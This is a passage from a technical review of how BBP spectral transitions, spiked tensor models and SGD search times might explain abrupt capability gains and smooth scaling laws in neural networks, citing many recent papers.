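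Higher exponents also make the rise more abrupt. Without noise or the slowdown near the top, R takes as long to go from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1 when k = 2. When k = 3, the first stage takes ten times as long as the second, and when k = 4, a hundred times. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that whenever k is at least 2, the initial search uses nearly all the data as d grows.

They illustrate this with simulations in 3,000 dimensions. They did four runs from random starts on f(x) = x², using 300,000 samples each, and four on x³ − 3x, using 90 million each. For both functions, the overlap began to rise quickly at visibly different times in different runs. When they started the runs at an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million samples were enough for either function, and the runs followed almost the same path. Most of the randomness, and most of the difference between the two tasks, therefore came from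 the search near zero overlap.

When k is above 2, the random starting point affects learning time much more than it does in online PCA. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that each neuron in a wide network learns its direction at a sharply defined time, which depends on its starting overlap. For k = 4, that time is proportional to 1/R², where R is the starting overlap. A neuron at the lower quartile of starting overlaps would need about 13 times as long as one at the upper quartile. A wide network needs only one neuron to start in a good position, so its learning time would vary less between seeds and would tend to be shorter. But the benefit of extra width fades quickly. By my calculation, going from 1,000 neurons to 10,000 would shorten the typical learning time by only about a quarter.

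A network that is still searching can look the same as one that will never learn. Ben Arous and colleagues give the example of fitting x² − 1 with a straight line, where the average loss is completely flat and SGD wanders indefinitely. In another of their examples, the overlap rises to about 0.71 and stays there because the function is mismatched. GPT-3's developers faced the same ambiguity when its scores on Word in Context stayed flat.

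### Signals in groups of three or more

A covariance matrix records how pairs of coordinates vary together. Some patterns appear only among three or more coordinates, and these can be recorded in an array called a tensor. An order-3 tensor has one entry for every combination of three coordinates. In the spiked tensor model, each entry is Gaussian noise plus a small contribution from the hidden direction, and λ sets the overall strength of these contributions.

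For an order-k tensor, Jagannath, Lopatto and Miolane (2018), in *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA*, give the best overlap that any method could achieve, whatever its running time. If t is the squared overlap, the best value maximises

λ²t^k + log(1 − t) + t.

The first term increases with the overlap t with the signal. The other two have a negative sum, which roughly reflects how few directions lie that close to the hidden one. Near t = 0, this sum is about −t²/2. With a matrix, k is 2, so the first term is λ²t², which is also quadratic. Once λ² exceeds 1/2, the first term is larger than the other two combined near zero, and the best t moves away from zero continuously. With k = 3, the first term is proportional to t³, which shrinks faster than t² near zero, so zero remains a local maximum however strong the signal is. A better solution has to appear some distance away, and the best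 overlap jumps when the total there exceeds its value at t = 0.

Solving the formula gives a jump from 0 to about 0.80 at λ ≈ 1.21 for order 3, and from 0 to about 0.90 at λ ≈ 1.41 for order 4. For order 4, the good solution is already a local maximum from λ ≈ 1.30, but an unrelated direction fits the noisy data better until λ ≈ 1.41.

Finding these solutions efficiently appears to take a much stronger signal than is needed in principle. *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2018) reports that the best known efficient methods need a strength of about d^((k−2)/4), and that gradient descent from a random start appears to need about d^((k−2)/2). For an order-3 tensor in 10,000 dimensions, these are roughly 10 and 100, ignoring constant factors, while a strength just above 1.21 is enough in principle. Averaging M independent copies of the tensor multiplies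 the strength by √M, so if one copy were just strong enough in principle, the efficient methods would need on the order of a hundred copies and gradient descent about ten thousand.

Ben Arous and colleagues trace the difficulty to the weakness of the signal around a random start, rather than to the many false peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. The same weakness causes the long search in SGD.

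*The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (2019) calls recovery between the two thresholds possible but hard. Below the lower threshold, no test for whether a signal is present can do even slightly better than guessing, although some tests can for matrices.

The boundary of the hard region is also less sharp than the BBP threshold. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) finds a sharp computational transition for spiked matrices but a gradual trade-off for tensors, where a longer running time makes up for a weaker signal. For tensors, the signal a learner needs would then fall steadily as its compute grew, and the problem would not become easy at any single point.

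Partial knowledge of the signal can remove the difficulty. *Statistical and computational phase transitions in spiked tensor estimation* (Lesieur, Miolane and colleagues, 2017) shows this for approximate message passing. If the hidden direction's coordinates average zero, these algorithms do no better than chance on tensors of order 3 or more, at any fixed noise level. If the average differs from zero, it provides information about where to start, and the hard region shrinks. For order 3 and normally distributed coordinates, both the hard region and the jump disappear once the average exceeds about 0.35 standard deviations.

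### Sparse signals and groups

Jumps can also occur with matrices, for example when the hidden direction is very sparse. *All-or-nothing statistical and computational phase transitions in sparse spiked matrix estimation* (Barbier, Macris and Rush, 2020) studies a noisy matrix of pairwise measurements in which only a small fraction ρ of the hidden coordinates are nonzero. In the limit as ρ goes to zero, the smallest achievable error drops from its maximum to zero when the signal-to-noise parameter passes 4|ln ρ|/ρ. The approximate message passing algorithm shows the same all-or-nothing behaviour, but only when the parameter reaches about 1/(eρ²).

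The gap between message passing and the theoretical minimum widens as the signal gets sparser. Message passing needs about twice the minimum when one coordinate in a hundred is nonzero, 13 times the minimum when one in a thousand is, and 100 times when one in ten thousand is. These ratios come from limiting formulas, and at any fixed ρ the error doesn't drop all the way to zero.

Another example is sorting items into equal-sized groups using noisy measurements of whether pairs of items belong together. The analysis by Lesieur and colleagues implies that the accuracy of message passing rises continuously from chance with up to four groups, but jumps with five or more. The measurements are of the same kind in both cases, so the number of groups alone can determine whether learning starts gradually or abruptly.

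### When PCA itself jumps

The ordinary BBP transition has a kink because the density of the noise bulk vanishes as a square root at its edge. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the density vanishes faster than linearly there, the overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold.

Such an edge can arise when the noise samples have unequal random weights, with very few near the maximum. In one of their examples, the weights lie between 0 and 1 with density 3(1 − f)² at weight f. Their formulas then give a jump whenever there are more dimensions than samples. With five times as many dimensions as samples, the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.89. With more samples than dimensions, the square-root edge returns and the transition is continuous.

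Finite size blurs this jump. The largest noise eigenvalue in a finite matrix typically falls well short of the theoretical edge, so an outlier can carry a good part of the signal even below the threshold. The shortfall varies between matrices, so the signal appears early in only some data sets. The average over many matrices is smooth, as it is for an ordinary BBP transition. For an N-by-N matrix, the width of the blurred region shrinks as N^(−1/a), where the density near the edge vanishes like the distance from it to the power a − 1. In the example a is 3, and the region shrinks more slowly for thinner edges, which have larger a.

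Casaburi and Vivo (2026), in *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*, describe another way a jump can occur. Their noise matrix comes from random points in space, with each entry depending on the positions of two points. This noise has strong directions of its own, so the signal can be present in the second or third eigenvector while the first is still pure noise. As the signal strengthens, its eigenvalue overtakes the leading one, and PCA abruptly switches to the eigenvector that contains it. As in Nadler's loss of tracking, the jump comes from keeping only the top eigenvector.

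### Which of these fits a seed-dependent jump?

If a larger network gets a stronger effective signal from each sample, as the comparison with language models requires, then online learning fits the classic capability plots better than the ordinary BBP formulas do. The table shows the overlaps for three spike strengths in 10,000 dimensions, with the data fixed at 58 samples per dimension and an online step size of 0.2.

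| Spike strength s | PCA | Online, median run | Online, middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.34–0.72 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

PCA recovers the signal well in every row. The online learner's overlap rises from almost zero to a high value as the signal quadruples, and it varies most between runs in the middle of that range. An information exponent of 3 or more would give a steeper rise and larger differences between seeds, so that case is the closest match to an abrupt, seed-dependent gain.

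That match depends on starting with almost no overlap. A language model that begins to learn addition already knows a good deal about digits and counting, and this knowledge may act like the warm starts in the simulations of Ben Arous and colleagues, which removed both the delay and most of the variation. The theory also assumes that the data contain no simpler correlation that would help the model find the skill, and nobody has shown this for real text.

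The discontinuous BBP transition also combines a jump with variation, but the variation comes from the noise matrix. If the noise is in the training data, two networks trained on the same text share it, so a new seed adds no variation. Seeds would matter if the noise came from the random starting weights, as in Park and colleagues' account.

For spiked tensors and very sparse signals, the jump in the best achievable overlap is a poor guide to training, since gradient descent may need a far stronger signal to find the solution. An eigenvalue crossing requires only that something else in the data dominates at first and that the output depends only on the leading direction. It is the easiest of these mechanisms to check, because the skill should already be visible in a lower-ranked direction of a model that still fails the task.

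## Do BBP transitions occur in trained neural networks?

BBP transitions occur in neural networks, at least in small ones. Researchers have derived them for the weights of a network in training, the matrix of similarities a network computes between its inputs, and the curvature of the loss. Simulations mostly agree with the derivations. The evidence linking these transitions to what a network can do is much weaker, and the standard theory doesn't cover the way weights change in language models.

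### Outliers in the weights

Park and colleagues solve the simplest case completely. A linear student network with D inputs and N outputs has to copy a teacher, a weight matrix **T** that contains a single direction. The student's weights start out random, with variance σ²/D. With unlimited data and full gradients, each training step moves every weight a fixed fraction ε, the step size, of the way to the teacher's value. After t steps the weights are

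**W** = a**W**₀ + (1 − a)**T**, with a = (1 − ε)^t.

As training shrinks the random start **W**₀ and strengthens the teacher's part, an outlier leaves the bulk of the matrix **WW**ᵀ once

1 − a > r^(1/4) σa, where r = N/D.

Suppose the network has half as many outputs as inputs, σ is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The outlier then appears when the weights have moved about 46% of the way to the teacher, between the fifth and sixth steps. The squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the teacher's direction is 0 at step 5, 0.46 at step 7 and 0.84 at step 10. In simulations with 100 outputs and 200 inputs, Park and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue matched the formula.

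This transition does not appear in the loss. The loss is half the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's, so in the example it falls by 19% at every step, both before and after the crossing. The teacher's pattern grows in the weights from the first step, and the threshold is only the point at which it becomes detectable in the top eigenvector. The transition could cause a capability jump only if a later part of the network relied on the top eigenvector, as PCA does, and this model has no such part.

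The derivations cover less as the networks become more realistic. For one-layer networks with a nonlinear output, Park and colleagues derive the critical step size only for the first update. In their simulations, the same boundary roughly separated aligned from unaligned networks after 75 updates. For networks with several layers, they analyze only the first layer. A threshold still exists when the data set is limited and every step uses all of it. In that case, more samples per input dimension widen the range of step sizes that produce an outlier.

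The theory gives no meaningful spectrum for a single SGD update, because a small batch has far fewer samples than input dimensions. The claim that outliers detach during SGD is therefore based on experiments.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* deals with another simplification in the BBP theorem, which assumes that the signal is independent of the noise. Training a deep network breaks this assumption because each update depends on activations and error signals that have already passed through the random starting weights, so the spike is correlated with the noise. The paper calculates how strongly the updates correlate with the starting weights as training proceeds, then puts those correlations into an equation whose solutions are the positions of the outliers.

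The predictions matched simulations of a network with three hidden layers that learned a function of one direction among ten inputs. For nonlinear networks, the theory applies only if the width is far larger than the input dimension, the batch size and the number of training steps.

The equations took too much computation to solve for real images, so the experiment tested only whether the same general pattern appeared. It used ResNets, a standard type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Over thousands of training steps, a few outliers separated from a bulk that otherwise stayed in place. This happened in networks up to 2,048 channels wide, and networks with 256 channels behaved much the same. Outliers therefore detach in practical networks, but there was no predicted threshold to compare them with, and the experiment compared singular values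 rather than accuracy.

### Signals that sink back into the bulk

An outlier can also disappear again. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, study a linear student trained on noisy examples from a one-direction teacher. The inputs vary ten times as much in some directions as in others. The student learns a hundred times more slowly in the low-variation directions, and when it fits them, it magnifies the noise in the examples tenfold.

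They study the sum of the weight matrix and its transpose, which is easier to solve than the usual **WW**ᵀ. Their theorem allows three outcomes, depending on the strength of the signal. A weak signal never produces an outlier, and a strong one produces an outlier that lasts. A signal of intermediate strength produces an outlier that appears once the student has learned the strong directions and vanishes when noise from the weak ones widens the bulk. The overlap rises from zero and returns to zero continuously, so it does not jump when the outlier appears or vanishes.

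They locate the boundaries between these outcomes numerically. The temporary outlier appears only if the inputs vary unevenly enough across directions, and when the variation is almost equal, only the other two outcomes remain. Simulations with 500-by-500 matrices matched the predicted spectra. The same three outcomes appeared when the input strengths followed a smooth power law instead of taking only two values.

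Coeurdoux and colleagues offer this as an explanation of early stopping, the practice of ending training before a network starts to fit noise. They compute the stopping time with the highest overlap, but they don't derive the error on new data. In their equations, the outlier disappears because the noise outgrows the signal, and the teacher's part of the weights keeps growing even after that.

This matters less for language models, because the late noise comes from fitting a fixed data set ever more closely, and language models are trained on most of their text only once. If the effect did occur in them, a skill would become visible in the spectrum during training and later disappear.

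### From an outlier to a solved task

An outlier can carry information about the data and still be useless for the task. In the XOR problem, for example, four clusters of points sit at the ends of a plus sign. The two clusters on the horizontal bar belong to one class, and the two on the vertical bar belong to the other. Both classes have their average at the centre, and no straight line separates them.

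In *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) send such points through one layer of neurons and record how similar the activations are for each pair of points. This table of similarities is called the conjugate kernel. They ask whether any of its leading eigenvectors aligns with the class labels, so that a linear classifier could use it.

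They prove that none does when the weights are random, the signal strength is fixed and the number of samples is proportional to the number of dimensions. They illustrate this with 5,000 points in 15,000 dimensions and 15,000 neurons. Two outliers lay outside the bulk, and their eigenvectors showed the four clusters clearly, but a straight line couldn't separate the classes. The data had crossed a BBP threshold for the clusters but not for the labels.

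They prove that any one of three changes can produce an eigenvector aligned with the labels:

- **A stronger signal:** the squared distance of the clusters from the centre, relative to the noise, grows as the square root of the number of samples.
- **Prepared weights:** the weights already contain a suitable learned direction on top of the random part.
- **Much more data:** the number of samples grows as the square of the dimension. In 15,000 dimensions, this means hundreds of millions of samples instead of thousands.

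In every case, the neurons' response must also include a component that behaves like x², because opposite clusters belong to the same class and the network has to give x and −x the same label. Neurons with the common tanh response fail under all three changes because tanh is antisymmetric.

The weights in this analysis are either random or random with a direction added, so the theorems cover when labels become readable from a network's features but not when training will produce those features. Cranston and colleagues tested trained weights on CIFAR-2, a two-class image set, and found that a linear method could group the images using a pretrained network's kernel.

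Park and colleagues come closest to connecting a transition during training with a task score. They trained networks with one hidden layer to predict age from about ten thousand face photographs, varying the step size and the variance of the starting weights. After 300 passes through the data, the error was low only in a central region of these settings.

No teacher is available for real photographs, so the researchers compared the leading weight directions of networks that started from different random seeds. Where the error was low, the directions agreed far more than expected by chance, and the leading ones resembled facial features. With small step sizes or very random starting weights, the directions agreed no better than chance. With step sizes somewhat too large, the networks shared one leading direction, but it reflected the main variation among the photographs rather than anything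 specific to age.

Agreement between seeds is only indirect evidence of a BBP transition, because any training that works will lead networks to learn something in common, whether or not an eigenvalue crosses a threshold. Even so, this is the largest system among these studies on which anyone has tied a BBP transition to a task score. The smallest GPT-3 model that matters for the arithmetic plots has billions of parameters and a far broader task. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with deeper networks, again looking only at the first layer. They did not vary network size or the amount of data, so their map of good and bad settings can't show whether scaling up would carry a network across the threshold.

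### Curvature before training

A BBP transition can also appear before training starts, in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss. The Hessian's eigenvectors include the directions in which the loss curves most and least. If an eigenvector with an outlying eigenvalue points partly towards the solution, a learner can use it as a guide.

Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026), in *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, look for this hint in phase retrieval, the task of recovering a hidden vector from the squared sizes of its projections. The task arises in optics, where a detector may record the brightness of light but not its phase. The student is a network with p hidden units and random weights. Using methods from theoretical physics rather than a rigorous proof, they calculate how many samples per input dimension are needed before the Hessian's lowest eigenvector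 correlates with the hidden vector.

Wider students generally need fewer samples. For a single hidden vector, the critical number in the limit of a very wide student is (a + 1)/2 samples per input dimension, where a is a constant in the loss that keeps very small outputs from dominating. As a approaches zero, this falls to half a sample per dimension, the minimum any method needs to recover part of the vector.

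Once the student is wide enough, the BBP transition also becomes discontinuous, so the overlap jumps. Just beyond that width, the critical amount of data can rise slightly before it falls again. This rise may not matter at realistic sizes, because the signal appears with less data than the limiting theory predicts, and that smaller amount always falls as the student gets wider in Annesi and colleagues' estimates.

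Their main results concern a random starting point, so they don't show that gradient descent will follow the hint. Annesi and colleagues cite Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, who found that, in finite dimensions, the initial curvature can help gradient descent reach good solutions. Coeurdoux and colleagues note that the same group observed the reverse transition during training, in which the outlier returns to the bulk of the Hessian.

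### What happens in language models

In language models, training reshapes the whole distribution of singular values rather than pulling a few outliers out of a fixed bulk. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* found this in GPT-style models between 192 and 1,536 units wide, trained on 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). A ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10, behaved similarly, with its bulk shifting downwards and growing a long upper tail.

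The likely reason is that a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, many more than its width, so training pushes the weights in many directions at once. The paper reproduces the effect in a linear network with many outputs, but only for the first training step. Most of the results above depend on the theory of a few separate spikes, which therefore doesn't describe language models, the only kind of network for which the capability jumps were reported.

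Xu (2026) raises a different objection in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, based on the path of the weights through training rather than the weights themselves. Xu saves the model every 200 steps, subtracts each saved version from the next, and stacks ten successive differences into a matrix with ten rows and one column per parameter. A consistent direction in training should appear as a large singular value of this matrix.

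Such a matrix is so elongated that the BBP threshold is very low, and practically any consistent movement would exceed it. With 124 million parameters and ten rows of equal, independent noise, a shared direction could be detected even if it made up only about one part in 35,000 of the total squared length of the updates. Xu concludes that the important boundary lies among the signals rather than at the BBP threshold.

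The measurements behind this conclusion need care because a measured singular value includes noise, whereas the threshold refers to the signal alone. In a run with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, even the smallest of the ten singular values was more than 20 times the nominal threshold. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, the smallest was at least 8 times the threshold. But ten rows of pure noise with 124 million columns would give singular values about 60 times the threshold, so a factor of 20 doesn't show that a signal is present.

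The differences between the singular values are better evidence. Pure noise would make all ten almost identical. In the story model, the second was on average 1.75 times the third at its peak, and the second direction exceeded a noise baseline in every window. The remaining values also varied hundreds of times more than they would under equal, independent noise. Xu attributes this to the optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update. The noise is therefore far from what the simple threshold formula assumes, and the true threshold could be much higher than the nominal one.

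### The gap between signals

Xu instead tracks the gap between neighbouring singular values. If two signals have nearly the same strength, a small disturbance can mix their directions, so neither is stable. If the gap is wide, each direction stays stable and training can keep moving along it. As with the eigenvalue crossings in PCA, the signals are already above the noise, and only their order or separation changes.

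Xu tested this on the 51-million-parameter story model with four random seeds. The ratio of the second singular value to the third rose while the model made 70–80% of its total improvement in loss. The ratio then levelled off, and fell below 1.2 at around step 7,500 in every seed, about when the loss stopped improving. When Xu switched the training text in the GPT-2 run from one web collection to another, the ratio of the third value to the fourth changed sharply within one or two checkpoints.

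These results don't yet show that the gap controls learning:

- **Timing:** with windows of ten updates, changes in the loss came before changes in the gap. The order reversed only with longer windows, which average over more of the past.
- **Choice of gap:** in the GPT-2 run, Xu picked the ratio that correlated best with the loss, at 0.87. The ratio one place higher in the list, which had mattered in the story model, correlated at only 0.21. A ratio chosen after the fact will tend to look good.
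- **Consistency:** in the story model, the correlation over the whole run ranged from 0.74 down to 0.19 across the four seeds. In two of them the plain speed at which the weights moved did better.
- **Confounding:** the switch of text in the GPT-2 run coincided with a change in the learning-rate schedule, which could alter the updates without any change in the data.

Xu also reports that gaps signalled grokking 600 to 1,700 steps in advance. In grokking, a small network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training examples, which would be closer to a capability jump than a change in loss is. But the timing depends on the matrix. On bracket matching and on SCAN, a test of following simple commands, the two leading singular values of the networks' query weights (part of the attention mechanism) were still within about 20% of each other when accuracy passed 95%. They moved far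 apart only afterwards.

Xu's objection applies to matrices of updates, which have ten rows and over a hundred million columns. A single layer's weight matrix has similar numbers of rows and columns, as do the kernels and Hessians in the other studies, and for those the BBP threshold is large enough that signals don't automatically pass it. Xu's measurements therefore don't refute Park and colleagues' account, but they do rule out treating the first detectable direction in a large model's updates as the onset of a skill.

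### Does scaling move a model towards the threshold?

A BBP transition inside a network can explain a jump across model sizes only if scaling up moves the network towards the threshold. If d is the number of parameters, scaling up with the same data raises the threshold, √(d/n), and so moves the network away from it. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters would have raised GPT-3's threshold by a factor of 3.7, yet only the larger model could add numbers.

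Increasing the data in proportion to the model leaves the threshold unchanged. If a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, the aspect ratio stays at 0.05 and the threshold at 0.22, so a skill with a strength of 0.2 remains hidden however large the model becomes. A larger system only makes the threshold sharper. Similarly, in the XOR results of Cranston and colleagues, no leading eigenvector of the random network's kernel aligns with the labels when samples and dimensions grow together and the signal stays fixed.

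In two studies of linear networks, greater width didn't make the crossing happen earlier in training either. In Park and colleagues' model, a network with more outputs crosses the threshold later. Making the network in the earlier example 16 times as wide would delay the outlier from step 6 to step 10. The result depends on how the starting weights and step sizes change with width. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* examines μP, a popular rule for setting them that is meant to make networks of different widths train alike. In its linear networks, μP made the time of the crossing almost independent of width.

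The comparison can still hold if d is a quantity that doesn't grow with the model, such as the input dimension or the number of independent ways in which text varies. The table shows the predictions under each reading of d.

| What d stands for | What grows | Effect on a fixed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Model only | Becomes harder to find |
| Number of parameters | Model and data in proportion | Never crosses |
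| Fixed dimension of the data | Data only | Crosses at a critical amount of data |
| Fixed dimension of the data | Model only, with s unchanged | No effect |
| Fixed dimension of the data | Model only, with s rising | Can cross at a critical size |

Only the last row can explain the GPT-3 results, and it requires s to be an effective strength that depends on both the network and the data. Something similar happens in phase retrieval, where Annesi and colleagues treat the input dimension and the student's width as separate variables, and a wider student generally needs less data. In that model, a network could cross the threshold through size alone.

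Even an infinitely wide student needs half a sample per dimension to cross the transition, so extra width can produce a crossing only when the amount of data lies between that minimum and what the narrow student needs. A jump with increasing model size would then occur only within that range, and adding data should move the jump to smaller models.

The XOR results suggest another way for s to rise. Weights that already contain a useful direction can reveal labels that random weights can't, even with the same data. A larger language model might learn some basic feature of numbers that a smaller one misses, and that feature could strengthen the signal for addition. But Cranston and colleagues add the useful direction by hand in their theorem, so we are still assuming that larger models learn such directions and smaller ones don't. None of these studies measured how a skill's effective strength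 changes with the size of a language model, and without that measurement we can't use the comparison to predict the size at which the skill would appear.

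## If features are learned at thresholds, why does the loss fall smoothly?

Measured scaling laws show the loss falling without steps. This can happen even if a network learns each feature at a threshold, as long as there are very many features, their thresholds lie far apart, and each feature accounts for only a small part of the loss. Since 2023, several groups have worked out how the small steps add up to a smooth curve, first as a hypothesis about language models and then mathematically for small networks.

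### Adding up the thresholds

Suppose a target depends on many hidden features, and the i-th feature has strength 1/i. Missing a feature adds the square of its strength to the error, so missing the tenth adds 0.01. In this example only, let n be the number of samples per dimension. The BBP threshold is then a strength of n^(−1/2), which acts as a noise level. A network learns the features stronger than this, which are the first n^(1/2). The remaining features leave an error equal to the sum of their 1/i² terms, which is close to n^(−1/2).

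| Feature | Samples per dimension at its threshold | Share of the unlearned variance it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 61% |
| 2nd | 4 | 39% |
| 3rd | 9 | 28% |
| 10th | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100th | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000th | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the step at feature i is about 1/i high and the gap to the next step is about 2/i wide. Both shrink as i grows, while the average slope stays at −1/2. The first few steps would be easy to see, but the hundredth would be too small to pick out on a plotted curve.

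A BBP transition is more gradual than this because the overlap starts from zero at the threshold. For a weak spike with x times the critical amount of data, 1 − R² is about 1/x. Feature i therefore contributes an error of 1/i² before its threshold and about 1/n after it. The n^(1/2) features already learned together add another n^(−1/2), which doubles the error but doesn't change the exponent. The loss curve then has slight changes of slope instead of vertical drops.

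If the strengths fall as i^(−γ) instead, the i-th threshold is at i^(2γ) samples per dimension and the error falls as n^(−1 + 1/(2γ)). This requires γ > 1/2. Otherwise, with infinitely many features, the unlearned ones would together outweigh the learned ones, however many the network had learned.

### Outliers leaving the bulk one by one

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives this behaviour for a network whose hidden units square their inputs. A teacher network of the same kind supplies the training answers, with random error added. Because of the squaring, the output depends on the weights only through one symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the features, and its eigenvalues are their strengths. In the teacher, the i-th largest strength scales as i^(−γ). The student, which is the network being trained, has at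 least as many hidden units as inputs. Training minimises its squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

The eigenvalues of the trained student are the same as those from a simple recipe:

1. Take the teacher's matrix and add a symmetric random matrix with noise level δ.
2. Subtract a fixed amount from every eigenvalue. A stronger penalty means a larger subtraction.
3. Replace any negative eigenvalue with zero.

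The BBP transition comes from the first step, and statisticians call the last two soft thresholding. Noise alone produces a bulk that ends at 2δ, and a feature of strength s produces an outlier at s + δ²/s once s exceeds δ. More data lowers δ, so the outliers leave the bulk one by one, starting with the strongest. When the penalty is weak, the number of outliers grows as (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), where n is again the total number of samples. With γ = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of features revealed.

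The student's error then splits into three parts:

- **Overfitting** is the noise that the student has learned, which is whatever part of the bulk survives the subtraction.
- **Underfitting** is the variance of the features that the student has missed, either because the bulk hides them or because the penalty has removed them.
- **Approximation error** is the inaccuracy in the features it has learned.

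Which part dominates depends on the penalty and the amount of data, and the exponent changes accordingly. For γ = 1 the results are:

| Penalty on the weights | Features still to learn? | Error falls as |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Yes | (n/d)^(−1/2) |
| Best choice | No | (n/d)^(−1) |
| Very strong | Yes | (n/d)^(−1) |
| Very strong | No | (n/d)^(−2) |

The first row is the worked example. Since one set of feature strengths can produce exponents of −1/2, −1 or −2, we can't infer the strengths from a measured scaling law without knowing how the network was regularised.

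If the penalty is too weak, the error can rise while the student is learning more features. As n approaches d², new outliers keep appearing, but the student also fits more of the noise, and this overfitting raises the error more than the new features lower it. The error peaks around n = d² and then falls, though a well-chosen penalty avoids the peak.

These results rest partly on a conjecture. The equations behind them come from the theory of approximate message passing, which mathematicians have justified only when n grows in proportion to d² and the penalty stays constant. The first row covers a much wider range, from roughly d samples to roughly d³, so Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations hold for any large n and d. To test this, they trained networks with 100 to 800 inputs at three penalty strengths. The errors closely followed the predicted curves across the whole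 range, and the eigenvalue histograms also matched the predictions.

*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) later proved the best achievable rate. The proof covers squares and a broad class of other response functions, but it holds the number of features fixed while d grows and doesn't address the overfitting peak. The k-th feature becomes learnable at about k^(2γ) samples per dimension, when a new outlier eigenvalue leaves the bulk of a suitable matrix. In one simulation with ten features, 2,000 dimensions and γ = 1, the slope of the error curve changed at about 100 samples per dimension, where the tenth and last feature should appear.

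The same proof shows that if feature strengths fall off too slowly, with γ below 1/2, the error stays near its starting value until the number of samples per dimension approaches the number of features. The total loss then has a long plateau, so staggered thresholds give a power law only when a few features are much stronger than the rest.

### Targets with more than one layer

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, prove similar thresholds for a layered target whose hidden features are complicated functions of the input. The exponent is the same, but a power of d replaces d in the thresholds. For γ above 1/2, their proof of the error rate assumes that the target's last step is linear, and they conjecture the rest. In simulations with 20 hidden features in 400 dimensions, the features appeared in the predicted order. Each one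 rose gradually because of finite-size rounding, so even a count of the learned features looked more like a steady rise than a series of jumps.

Layered structure in the target can also make the total loss fall in a large step. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) calculates the lowest possible error for a target with two hidden layers. This error drops whenever a new feature of the second layer becomes learnable. Most of these drops are too small to see on the paper's plot, but the first removes most of the error because the whole first layer and the strongest features of the second become learnable together. If many skills share one missing component, learning that component could show up even in the overall loss.

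### The same sum during training

These results concern the best use of a fixed data set, whereas Ren and colleagues study online SGD, which is closer to how language models learn. Their teacher adds up the outputs of many neurons, each with its own direction, and the p-th neuron has strength p^(−β). Every neuron has an information exponent k greater than 2, so SGD takes a long time to find each neuron's direction.

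Up to logarithmic factors, the student recovers the p-th neuron after

p^β d^(k/2 − 1) / η

steps, where η is the step size. The overlap is close to zero until just before this time and close to 1 just after it. The loss then drops by about the square of the neuron's strength, p^(−2β). Adding up the drops gives a total loss that falls as t^(−(2β − 1)/β) after t steps. With β = 1, the student takes ten times as long to find the tenth neuron as the first, and the loss falls as 1/t.

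This sum would fail if learning one direction disturbed the others. Ren and colleagues prove that the disturbance is negligible when the student's weights start very small. Small neurons barely affect one another, and once the student has matched a teacher neuron, that teacher neuron no longer contributes to the error and so no longer influences the training of the other student neurons.

The exponent differs from the one for quadratic networks because the step size is fixed. Finding a weaker neuron requires a smaller step size, or random errors will swamp its signal. If we choose the best step size for each amount of data, the loss falls as n^(−1 + 1/(2β)), the same law as before. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) also finds a power law with online SGD when the units square their inputs, so a power law doesn't require an information exponent above 2.

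Ren and colleagues' formula includes the size of the network, which the basic BBP comparison leaves out. A student with m neurons can learn roughly m directions, so its loss levels off at about m^(1 − 2β). In this account, a larger network succeeds because it has room for weaker features, whereas the earlier argument about GPT-3 assumed that a larger network gets more signal from the same data. More training data should have helped the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with addition if it lacked signal, but would not have helped if it lacked room.

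The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, perpendicular teacher directions and far fewer directions than dimensions. Ren and colleagues relaxed the last condition in a simulation with 1,024 teacher neurons in 2,048 dimensions and β = 0.8. They trained students of several widths, using exact average gradients instead of gradients from single samples. The individual drops merged into a smooth curve. With the best width for each amount of compute, the loss fell slightly faster than the predicted −1/3 power of compute. They attribute the difference to the simulation's finite number of features.

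### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea of a smooth loss made of small jumps into the discussion of language models. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks entirely. The network learns them in order of usefulness, and the k-th helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(α + 1)). A network with the first K quanta then has an excess loss proportional to K^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls with model size N as N^(−α). If each needs the same number of relevant examples, it falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α + 1)).

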